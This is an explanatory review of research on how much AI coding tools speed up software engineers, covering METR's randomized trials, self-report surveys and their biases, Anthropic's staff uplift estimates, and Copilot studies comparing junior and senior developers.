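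The trial has too little data on developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience to show whether AI sped them up. At first this group contained one developer, who was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer was slower with AI, and including their tasks brings the estimated effect of AI for the group to about zero. The trial therefore gives reason to doubt that a few days of practice would have removed the slowdown, but it does not rule out that a year of daily use would.

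The models were also early ones, since the developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4. Becker and colleagues reject outdated models as a cause of the slowdown because the models were among the best available at the time. They considered it a real possibility that later models would speed up developers in the same setting. The 19% slowdown is best read as a measurement of one generation of tools.

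Others pointed to the hourly pay, which didn't reward finishing quickly. Becker and colleagues had considered paying by the task, but thought developers might then split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards. Hourly pay could explain the result only if it slowed work with AI more than work without it. That is possible, because developers can turn to something else while they wait for an agent, and the recordings showed more idle time with AI. But this effect would be hard to separate from the distraction that agents cause in ordinary jobs, where most engineers aren't paid by the task either.

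The choice of tasks is a more serious weakness. Developers described the tasks as normal work but on the small side, and the trial left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. One participant later said they had held back some important or daunting tasks because they might have had to do them without AI, as well as large, open-ended projects that were harder to describe in advance. Another told METR they would be unlikely to join a future trial for a similar reason. While recruiting, Becker and colleagues had seen no sign that developers were holding back tasks, and they listed this among the possible causes for which the evidence was inconclusive. Within a year, it had become the main obstacle to measuring AI's effect on developers' speed.

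### The late-2025 trial

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported on a second trial that began in August 2025. Developers again listed their tasks before being randomly assigned which ones they could do with AI. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, providing more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the early-2025 trial. The developers had a median of ten years' experience. METR now paid them $50 an hour, and many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

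| Trial | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in completion time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Spending 18% less time on each task means working about 1.22 times as fast, and spending 4% less means working about 1.04 times as fast. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

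The change from +19% to −18% is more striking, and a rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that chance would rarely produce one that large if the groups were comparable. But six of the 16 developers did not come back, the pay had fallen by two thirds, and the tasks were different. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI had become more helpful since early 2025, but it regards the trial as only very weak evidence of how much more.

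### Why METR distrusts the data

The biggest problem is that developers who expect the most from AI stayed away. Participants had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI, and a growing share of developers told METR they didn't want to, even though METR would pay them for work they chose themselves. One of the original participants was torn between wanting to help and liking AI too much to give it up. If the developers who refuse are also the ones who gain the most, the average speedup among those who remain will underestimate the average for all developers.

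Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they also held back some tasks. One described avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, because being assigned to do it without AI would be so painful.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI shortens six of them by 5% and the other four by 60%, so all ten would take 14.6 hours instead of 20, or 27% less time. If the developer submits only the first six, METR will measure a 5% reduction, even with accurate timing. Randomization doesn't correct this, because it balances only the tasks that enter the trial.

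A few developers also dropped tasks after the coin flip. They were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those. If the unfinished tasks were the ones that would have taken longest, the remaining tasks without AI were unusually quick, which again makes AI look less useful than it was.

The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made all of this worse, since some people will put up with a long day of typing for the higher rate but not the lower one. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that rising expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals. But the pay and the tools changed together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

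Agents also made developers' time harder to measure. If a developer gives an agent one task, works on another for 40 minutes, and then spends 15 minutes checking the agent's result, the first task takes 15 minutes of attention but 55 minutes from start to finish. METR had asked for active time in the early-2025 trial, when developers mostly watched the agent work. Some participants now said they found it hard to report the time they had spent. If they reported all 55 minutes, the same 40 minutes would count toward both tasks and AI would look slow. If they reported only 15, they might leave out the effort of switching between tasks.

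Even accurate task times would not have shown how much value AI added. Some developers chose different kinds of tasks because they had agents, and some wrote different amounts of tests or documentation, or code of different quality, depending on whether they could use AI. As with the extra dashboards, the time saved can then overstate the gain in value.

Most of these problems push the estimate in the same direction, so METR thinks it is probably a lower bound on the speedup. METR also notes that the refusals and withheld tasks seem to involve a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. Suppose AI cuts the time for submitted tasks by 4%, as it did for the new developers, and the time for withheld tasks to nothing. For developers to work three times as fast overall, as the median respondent in METR's 2026 survey reported, withheld tasks would have to make up about 65% of their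 work, measured in hours without AI. That share seems too high for the developers in this trial, though it may not be for those who refused to join.

### Differences between tasks and developers

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of data METR published, estimated that tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole sample. The time fell by 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. This matches the early-2025 trial, where AI did best on the tasks that developers had picked out as suitable.

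To compare developers, TFD used a model that estimates a separate effect for each person but assumes the effects are spread around a common average. This keeps a person with only a few lucky tasks from looking exceptional. The largest individual effect was a 25% cut in time, or about 1.33 times the speed.

TFD also made a rough guess at the missing data. It assumes that half of the sample is missing and that the missing half resembles the best results in the half METR has. Adding the 7-point gap between the two kinds of task to the overall 6% gives 13%, and the average of 6% and 13% is 9.5%. The same steps turn the top developer's 25% into 28.5%. The average of 9.5% and 28.5% is about 19% with these rounded numbers, and TFD reports 20%.

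This guess is deliberately biased toward large speedups, and TFD warns that no method can properly correct for tasks nobody recorded. TFD also chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimenting, partly because it gave a larger difference between tasks, so the 12% may be too high even for the tasks in the sample. But 20% is not an upper limit. A task that falls from 20 hours to two takes 90% less time, and the recorded data contain no tasks like that.

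### What METR tried next

METR considered several ways around the refusals. It could run shorter, more intensive trials and pay more. It could randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or not at all. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but joining would be even less attractive to people who rely on AI, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Or it could give everyone the same task, so that nobody could choose what to submit.

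The newest result comes from a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November. It randomly assigned each participant to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which trains an existing AI model further on new data. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

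Every participant had an AI model, so nobody had to give one up, and because the task was fixed, nobody could withhold tasks. But the 1.8x is the gain from replacing one strong model with a stronger one, and it does not measure the gain over working by hand. The participants were also optimizing a program that METR had picked for them, with running time as a clear measure of success. Maintainers fixing their own projects have no such measure, and they also have to satisfy reviewers and existing users. METR's research notes up to the end of November 2026 include no newer trial that compares developers with and without AI on code they know, so its late-2025 estimates remain its latest for that setting.

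## Why do engineers misjudge how much AI speeds them up?

In METR's early-2025 trial, working with AI barely changed developers' estimates of its effect on their speed. Becker and colleagues found that developers forecast a 24% cut in completion time on average and still believed after the study that AI had cut it by 20%, although tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, later believed they had needed 80, and actually needed about 119.

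METR is more confident that the developers misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down. Even the low end of the slowdown's confidence interval, 2%, is 22 percentage points away from what the developers believed. METR also expects the misjudgement to apply in more settings than the 19% slowdown.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long. The correlation between forecast and actual times (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect one) was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they misjudged how AI would affect the time tasks took.

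People who had never worked on the projects were even further off. Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate prediction. The economists predicted that AI would cut completion time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

Engineers can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier experiment in which programmers wrote a basic web server. Those using GitHub Copilot took 56% less time than those without it, but estimated their gain at only about 35%. The estimates from the two studies, 20% in METR's and 35% in the earlier one, are much closer together than the measured effects. Perhaps engineers asked how AI affects their work partly report what they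 expect of AI in general.

### Explanations for the gap

The best-supported explanation is that engineers do each task only once, with AI or without it, so they never see how long it would have taken the other way. The developers in the trial recorded their own times, so they knew fairly well how long tasks took with AI. But their belief that AI had saved 20% implies that a task they finished in 119 minutes would have taken about 149 without it, when it would really have taken 100. They could not easily have noticed the error by comparing their two sets of tasks, because each developer completed only about 15 in total and the tasks varied a lot in length. The lack of a comparison doesn't explain why they erred in AI's favour. Their expectations probably do, since the outside experts erred the same way without doing any of the work.

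Waiting for an agent may feel like rest rather than work. But that can explain little of the gap, because forgetting the roughly 5 minutes per task that developers spent waiting would reduce 119 only to 114, not to 80. Idle time could add to the effect, and waiting could matter more with later agents, which can run for much longer without attention.

Developers might also mistake less effort for less time, since some in the trial found the work easier with AI. But a survey of 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot, reported in *Beyond the Commit* (2026), suggests that engineers can tell the two apart. Although 86% were satisfied with Copilot, about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied but reported saving only 30 minutes, while more than 100 reported saving over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. This suggests that enjoying a tool doesn't automatically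 make people think it is fast, and that continued use, as by most developers in METR's trial, is weak evidence that a tool saves time.

Engineers may also remember successes longer than failures, or overestimate successes at first. Anthropic saw such overestimates after it gave its staff Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations in April 2026. In the first weeks, employees claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that people had underrated. None of the 21 possible causes that Becker and colleagues examined concerned memory,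 so any role it played in their trial is a guess.

### METR's survey of technical workers

METR tried to get better estimates in its 2026 survey by asking one question about speed (how much longer tasks would take without AI) and three about value. One value question asked how many months people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of them, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value. METR expected similar answers to two of the value questions, which asked for the same quantity in different words, but the answers differed noticeably, so respondents evidently had no precise figure in mind.

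The survey used the same wording to ask about three dates. The median respondent put the value gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. In early 2025, developers in METR's first trial had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, which is equivalent to working 1.3 times as fast, but they were slower with AI. The survey reached different people doing different work, so the trial doesn't prove the survey's 1.3x figure wrong. But the match suggests that people's memories of 2025 reflect what engineers believed then, which isn't necessarily what happened.

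Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR suspects that the survey attracted people with strong or unusual views on AI. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200. It removed 10 responses with many signs of poor data, such as contradictory answers.

METR's own employees reported the smallest value gains from AI of any group. METR tentatively thinks the most likely reason is that its employees knew engineers had misjudged AI's effect on their speed in the first trial, and corrected for this. They may also have overcorrected, or done work that AI helps less.

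METR looked closely at the seven people who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described achievements that did not fit METR's sense of what agents can do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this person was producing more work without creating ten times as much value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two. These are the most extreme claims in the survey, so the rest may be more accurate.

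METR also asked what people would give up to keep AI. The median answer was 29% of a month's salary for a month's access, which is consistent with a large gain. But employers receive most of the value of an engineer's output, so an engineer's willingness to pay is a poor measure of that value. Some respondents also offered more than their whole salary.

Surveys have generally shown larger gains than experiments. Part of the difference may be real, because most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when the tools were much better.

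### Three measures of uplift

An engineer who fills saved hours with extra dashboards can be accurate about time and still mislead anyone who wants to know how much more valuable the work has become. In a separate note, METR distinguishes three measures of uplift, the factor by which AI raises output:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is how many times faster AI makes the work that people would do without it.
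- **Uplift on new tasks** is how many times longer the work they do now would take without AI.
- **Uplift in value** is how many times more valuable their output is with AI, after they have changed what they work on.

METR gives the example of an engineer who works an 8-hour day. Without AI, a document and a pull request each take an hour, and the engineer produces four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

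The old workload, four of each, takes 8 hours without AI and 6 with it. Uplift on old tasks is 8/6, a gain of 33%. The new workload takes 8 hours with AI and would take 12 without it, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 50%. To calculate value, METR assumes that a day's output is worth

value = √(documents × pull requests)

so that the engineer needs some of both. The value rises from √16 = 4 to √32 = 5.66, or by 41%.

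The value gain falls between the other two gains, and the same reasoning applies more generally. With AI, the engineer could finish the old workload in 6 hours and spend the other 2 on more of the same mix, producing a third more of everything. The engineer would change the mix only to do better than that, so the value gain must be at least 33%. Without AI, the engineer could have produced two thirds of the new workload in 8 hours but chose four documents and four pull requests, which must have been worth at least as much. The new workload is therefore worth at most one and a half times the old one, a gain of at most 50%.

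In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove this for any number of tasks, assuming mainly that doubling the amount of every task doubles the value and that people choose the most valuable mix their time allows. The second assumption requires people to know how much AI speeds up each task. If they are as wrong about this as the developers in METR's first trial, they may move time to tasks where AI slows them down, and then the order can reverse.

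The gap between the measures widens as AI's effect on one kind of task grows. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes 5 hours without AI and 1 hour with it, and a document takes 1 hour either way. The engineer again splits the day equally between the two, so the output goes from 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request to 4 documents and 4 pull requests.

| Measure | Pull requests 2 times as fast | Pull requests 5 times as fast |
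|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

In the second case, an engineer could correctly say that today's work would take three times as long without AI, even though it is worth only 2.24 times what they would otherwise have produced in the same time.

METR's researchers use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would once have taken. Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them started building apps for private use when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would once have taken months and now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain. But that person had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that the apps were never worth much. Kwa gives examples from work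 at METR, where colleagues generated a tool to display the dependencies between a project's tasks and redid all of a project's statistics as a single sanity check.

A few hours of such work can largely determine an answer about speed. METR gives the example of someone who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, while AI doesn't affect the other 36 hours. The week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, a speed uplift of 3.9x. Less than three hours on the website would be enough to reach the survey's median of 3x. METR was surprised that the survey's answers for speed and value were not further apart.

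Cadillac tasks cannot explain the misjudgement in METR's first trial, where developers chose their tasks before the coin flip.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average they reported being 50% more productive with Claude, compared with 20% a year earlier, and 14% reported more than doubling their productivity. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, including dashboards and exploratory projects, would not have happened otherwise. Some spent more time on tasks with Claude than without, mostly because they had to clean up its code or work to understand it.

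By March 2026 the estimates were much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a poll of 130 people from its research teams, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on regardless, which should have ruled out Cadillac tasks, but METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may think of their current tasks anyway. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents might not have thought carefully about the definition.

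In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic reported an employee productivity gain of about 4x but judged that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Both can be true because AI research depends on computing power as well as employees' work. Researchers need computing power to test promising ideas at scale, and AI doesn't give them more of it.

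Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts rough numbers on this. Redwood, a research organisation that works on AI safety, assumes that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to

(speed of the staff)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If everyone works four times as fast with the same computing power, algorithms improve 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress is then roughly 1.75 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood considers quite different ones plausible.

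So a fourfold uplift for each employee may not double overall progress, though in Redwood's model it comes fairly close, since a doubling takes about 5.3x. Anthropic estimates that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x. If progress rises as a fixed power of the uplift, as Redwood's formula assumes for algorithms, Anthropic's estimate implies that a 4x uplift speeds up progress by only about 1.3x. Kwa notes that Anthropic has not published the method behind its estimate, so outsiders can't tell why the two estimates differ so much.

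The other possibility is that employees were not four times as productive. Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that they were about 1.55 times as productive. It means by this that the company is as well off with AI as it would be if employees had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, 1.55 times as fast. By the same formula, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

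Redwood complains that Anthropic did not at first say what it meant by "productivity uplift". Besides Redwood's preferred definition, the phrase could mean how many extra employees would be as useful as the AI, how much longer last week's work would have taken without it, or how much of the work AI does. Adding an employee helps less than doubling an existing employee's speed, because people have to coordinate. A company's staff could therefore report quite different numbers for the same tools.

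The surveys before March 2026 were weaker still. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of the Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 system cards. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the framing and detail of the questions, and people's poor record of answering such questions accurately.

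In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In August, the technology news site SiliconANGLE covered a risk report in which Anthropic again said that the overall pace of progress had not doubled, though it was less confident about this than before.

### How experienced programmers rate work with AI

Engineers' feelings about working with AI do not simply follow their estimates of its speed. For *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), Mali, Leinonen and Edwards surveyed 48 people who program with AI, 33 of them software engineers, between June and September 2026. Respondents rated 26 statements, such as "I use a debugger to step through code line by line", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it.

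Mali and colleagues subtracted the rating without AI from the rating with AI, so a negative difference means people agreed less with a statement when they used AI. Five statements describe bad experiences, such as losing track of what code is supposed to do. For these they reversed the scale, so a negative difference means the bad experience was more common with AI.

| Experience | Respondents | Average without AI | Average with AI | Difference |
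|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under five years | 14 | 3.56 | 3.46 | −0.10 |
| Five years or more | 34 | 3.84 | 3.20 | −0.64 |

The more experienced group therefore rated programming with AI lower than programming without it, by about two thirds of a point on average. The survey didn't measure speed, so these ratings don't show that AI made them slower. A lower rating doesn't always mean that they disliked the change, either. The largest drop, −1.73 across all 48 respondents, was for searching documentation or forums. Engineers may do less of that because an assistant answers their questions immediately, which would save time.

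Other changes are harder to see as benefits. With AI, respondents were less likely to enter deep focus (−1.23), felt less control over the design of their code (−1.17), and talked through problems with colleagues less (−0.94). They also switched between tasks more (+0.56). Ratings for writing, refactoring and fixing code hardly changed, even though the tools write code. Some respondents may have counted code that an agent wrote for them as their own.

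The comparison between experience groups is exploratory, because Mali and colleagues chose it after collecting the data. About half of the gap comes from the experienced group's higher ratings for work without AI, which may partly reflect nostalgia. Eight of the nine students were in the less experienced group, so the difference may be partly due to the kind of programming people do. The survey also didn't define "programming with AI", so one person may have rated autocomplete and another an autonomous agent.

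Expectations affected these ratings too. Nine more people, who had never programmed with AI, answered the same questions. They rated work without AI almost exactly as the users did but expected work with AI to be much worse, including writing code and fixing bugs, where users had noticed little change. They may have expected too little of AI, whereas people in METR's trial expected too much.

In another survey, *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners how long a task that used to fill a working day would take with AI. About 95% thought it would take less time, and senior practitioners were more likely than the others to choose the largest saving offered, 75%. The researchers warn that optimism and a wish to give the expected answer may have raised these estimates. But if experienced engineers tend to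 report both the largest time savings and the greatest loss of focus and control, their estimates don't simply reflect a general liking for AI.

### What self-reports are good for

Engineers report the direction of a change more reliably than its size. In *Evolving with AI*, 82.3% of respondents said that AI tools had increased their productivity, which fits the extra typing logged in AI users' editors. The logs don't measure the size of the gain, because the number of characters typed doesn't show how long a task took or what it was worth. But in METR's first trial, developers got even the direction wrong. METR therefore treats surveys as a flawed but useful complement to trials and company records.

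METR and Redwood Research both think the most important improvement is to define the quantity engineers are asked to estimate. If asked "How much more productive are you with AI?", each person can choose a different measure of uplift. A team lead could instead ask engineers to list what they finished last week, mark what they would have done without AI, and estimate how long each item would have taken by hand. The marked items give an estimate of uplift on old tasks, and the whole list gives an estimate of uplift on new tasks. The estimates may still be wrong, but the lead will know what they refer to.

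METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge value more objectively than the people doing the work. Redwood would rather ask employees who understand the definitions in detail, even if they aren't representative of the whole company. Redwood also wants companies to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it.

METR recommends keeping surveys short, since many of its own respondents tired of the questions. It would also like to survey the same people repeatedly, so it could compare their forecast for 2027 with what they report that year. Finally, when a survey asks how much money people would want in return for giving up AI for a month, METR suggests creating some chance that they will actually lose access and receive the sum they name. Respondents would then have a reason to think harder about what AI is worth to them.

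## Do senior engineers gain more or less than junior ones?

Studies disagree about whether junior or senior engineers gain more from AI. The finding that junior engineers gain most comes mainly from trials of autocomplete in 2022 and 2023, and the evidence for it is weaker than short summaries of those trials suggest. Research on public GitHub code up to the end of 2024 found that senior engineers gained most. Research at Microsoft in early 2026, when engineers there had begun to use command-line agents, found that junior and senior engineers both gained more than those in between.

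### Trials of autocomplete

In May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). This is the experiment in which programmers underestimated how much time Copilot had saved them. The researchers randomly chose who could use Copilot, and the others could still search the web. Everyone received a skeleton program, a description of what the server should do, and twelve automatic tests. The researchers timed each programmer until the code passed all twelve tests, and paid faster programmers more, up to $160 for finishing within half an hour.

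In each group, 35 people finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). The task suited autocomplete unusually well. The description left almost no design decisions to make and there was no existing code to break, so nearly all the work was typing.

The programmers had six years of experience on average. Peng and colleagues estimated how the time saved varied with experience, age, daily hours of programming and several other characteristics. The saving was about 8 minutes smaller for each extra year of experience, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063, where the threshold is 0.05). The evidence was stronger that people who programmed more each day saved more time, about 12 minutes for each extra hour.

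Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave a more realistic task to 96 Google engineers who had each worked there for at least a year. In summer 2024, the engineers started from an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines, and had to add a service that records messages in Google's file storage. This meant navigating unfamiliar code, updating the build and test files, and getting every test to pass. They were randomly assigned to work with or without three AI features in their editor: autocomplete, a paste command that adapts code to its new surroundings, and a box for describing an edit in words. Engineers with AI took about 21% less time after adjustment for other differences between them, though the confidence interval was wide.

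Senior engineers finished the Google task faster than junior ones, but that doesn't mean AI helped them more. If AI cut a senior engineer's time from 100 minutes to 79 and a junior's from 150 to 118, the senior would be faster both times, but each would have gained about 21%. Paradis and colleagues had predicted that AI would speed up seniors more, but in summarizing their results they mention a difference in gains only between engineers who spend more and fewer hours a day on code. Those who spent more hours seemed to gain more, as in the web-server trial, but the difference in the Google study could have been chance.

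Most claims that juniors gain more go back to *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), which analysed trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Between September 2022 and December 2023, the three companies gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers or teams and let the rest have it later. The 4,867 developers in the final sample did their normal jobs, and the main outcome was the number of pull requests they completed each week.

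Many developers who were offered Copilot didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and take-up passed 40% only after two reminders the following February. Because users and non-users may differ in other ways, Cui and colleagues compared everyone who had been offered Copilot with everyone who had not, then divided the difference by how much the offer had raised use. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers who had the offer completed 3.9% more pull requests than those who didn't. If the offer raised use by about 18 percentage points on average, as the published figures imply, developers who took up Copilot because of it completed about 22% more (3.9/0.18).

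The main estimates, which give more weight to weeks when the two groups' use differed most, are gains of 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer. Only the Microsoft gain is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. The combined gain is 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Accenture abandoned an earlier trial when it laid off 42% of the participants. Including a rough estimate from that trial lowers the combined gain to 21%.

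Cui and colleagues could compare gains by experience only at Microsoft, where they split developers at the median in three different ways.

| How Cui and colleagues split developers | Gain from using Copilot, lower half | Gain from using Copilot, upper half | p-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years at Microsoft | +39% | +13% | 0.21 |
| Job grade | +40% | +7% | 0.13 |
| Pull requests before the trial | +33% | +24% | 0.65 |

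The gaps by years and grade are large and in the same direction, but all three could easily be due to chance. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and call the pattern suggestive, though they state without qualification in their abstract that less experienced developers gained more.

A second comparison gives clearer gaps. In junior grades, developers offered Copilot completed 13% more pull requests than those not offered it, while in senior grades they completed 8% fewer. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large between the two groups. But this comparison counts everyone offered Copilot, whether or not they used it, and developers with fewer years at Microsoft were more likely to start using it (82% against 72% by the end) and to keep using it. The result therefore combines take-up with the effect of use, which might matter to a manager deciding whether to buy the tool but doesn't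 show who gains more from using autocomplete. Low take-up also can't explain why seniors offered Copilot completed fewer pull requests, because people who ignore a tool neither gain nor lose from it. Either that drop is due to chance or the offer slowed some of them down.

### Gains on GitHub up to 2024

Code on GitHub over roughly the same period shows the opposite pattern. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) studied over 30 million commits to open-source Python projects from 2019 to 2024. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions, using human examples mostly from 2018, before capable models existed. To make the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human example in English and a second write new code from the description. They estimated that by the end of 2024, AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

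Daniotti and colleagues then compared the number of commits that each of about 100,000 American developers made in different quarters, allowing for trends that affected everyone. An increase in AI-written code from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. The increase in commits was 6.2% for experienced developers. Early-career developers had no statistically significant increase, even though developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for those who had been there longest. Experienced developers who used AI also began to combine software libraries in ways that were new to them, which suggests that they were moving into unfamiliar kinds of work. Early-career developers showed no clear change in how they combined libraries.

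These estimates are much smaller than those from the trials, likely in part because the classifier sometimes mistakes human code for AI code or the reverse, which tends to shrink any effect. Daniotti and colleagues show that correcting for such errors raises their estimates substantially. If the classifier makes more mistakes on beginners' code, it could also hide a gain among beginners. Developers also chose when to use AI, and their use may have coincided with new projects. Still, the study covers far more people than the three trials combined, and its results don't support the idea that juniors gained most from the early tools.

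### Microsoft's engineers in 2025

Two later studies at Microsoft compare each engineer's weeks with and without AI. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 engineers in the company's cloud and AI division for 43 weeks of 2025. The engineers used Copilot inside their code editors. For each week, Heilman and colleagues counted an engineer's interactions with Copilot, meaning the suggestions it made, the suggestions the engineer accepted, and the prompts the engineer wrote. They then fitted this model:

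log(expected pull requests) = engineer + week + 0.021 × coding hours + 0.031 × browser hours + usage

The engineer term covers whatever stays the same about a person, such as skill or role. The week term covers events that affect everyone, such as holidays. The two hours terms account for engineers producing more in weeks when they spend longer in the code editor or the web browser. The usage term is 0 in weeks without Copilot, 0.190 in weeks with 1 to 41 interactions, 0.332 with 42 to 164, and 0.340 with 165 or more. As in the METR regression, these can be converted to percentages because of the logarithm. In weeks with 165 or more interactions, engineers completed e^0.340 − 1 = 40.5% more pull requests than in weeks without Copilot, for the same hours of coding and browsing. Weeks with 42 to 164 interactions went with a gain of 39%, so the heaviest use added almost nothing more.

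Heilman and colleagues ran several checks for other explanations:

- If engineers simply use more AI of every kind in productive weeks, then Copilot in Word or Teams should also go with more pull requests. It made almost no difference, at most about 3%.
- If a team's deadline raised both Copilot use and output, an engineer's use should go with more pull requests from teammates. Theirs rose by only 1–2%.
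- If engineers were splitting the same work into smaller pieces, the gain should be largest for small pull requests. It was largest, at 70%, for those that changed seven or more files.

Heilman and colleagues acknowledge one remaining alternative explanation, that the kind of work affects both Copilot use and output. Suppose an engineer at the online shop spends a week in the code editor tracing why some customers were charged twice. That takes a lot of reading, few prompts, and perhaps one small fix. The next week, the same engineer builds three reports that the sales team has described in detail, with hundreds of Copilot interactions and a pull request for each report. The hours are equal, so the model attributes the difference in output to Copilot, although much of it came from the kind of work. Heilman and colleagues did not break their results down by grade or length of service.

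### Microsoft's command-line agents in 2026

Murphy-Hill and colleagues did break their results down by seniority. They studied two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, from 5 January to 29 April 2026. Their headline result is that engineers who started using either tool in the first week merged 24% more pull requests than forecast without the tools. To make the forecast, they divided engineers who never used the tools into ten groups and used data from 461 earlier days to model how the adopters' daily output moved with that of the groups. The model then predicted the adopters' output from January onward based on the non-users' output over the same period.

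The interval around the 24% estimate runs from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be chance. As a check, the researchers applied the same method as if the tools had arrived in October 2025. It estimated an effect of −1.1%, with an interval that included zero, as expected for a date when nothing had changed.

Like difference-in-differences, this method can't account for events that affected only adopters, such as a large product launch that spring. Engineers who start using a tool in its first week are also likely to be the most enthusiastic, so the 24% may not apply to colleagues who start later because their manager tells them to.

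Their second design compares each engineer's weeks with the tools only to that engineer's weeks without them. Engineers merged 15.0% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50.1% more when they used one on five or more. But the model doesn't account for hours spent coding. A week in which someone uses a coding agent every day is probably a week of coding every day, while a week without one may be full of meetings. Heilman and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. When they measured use by days instead of interactions, their estimate for the heaviest users rose from 40.5% to 54%, and they describe days of use as largely a stand-in for days spent coding. Much of the 50.1% increase therefore likely reflects how much time engineers spent coding that week.

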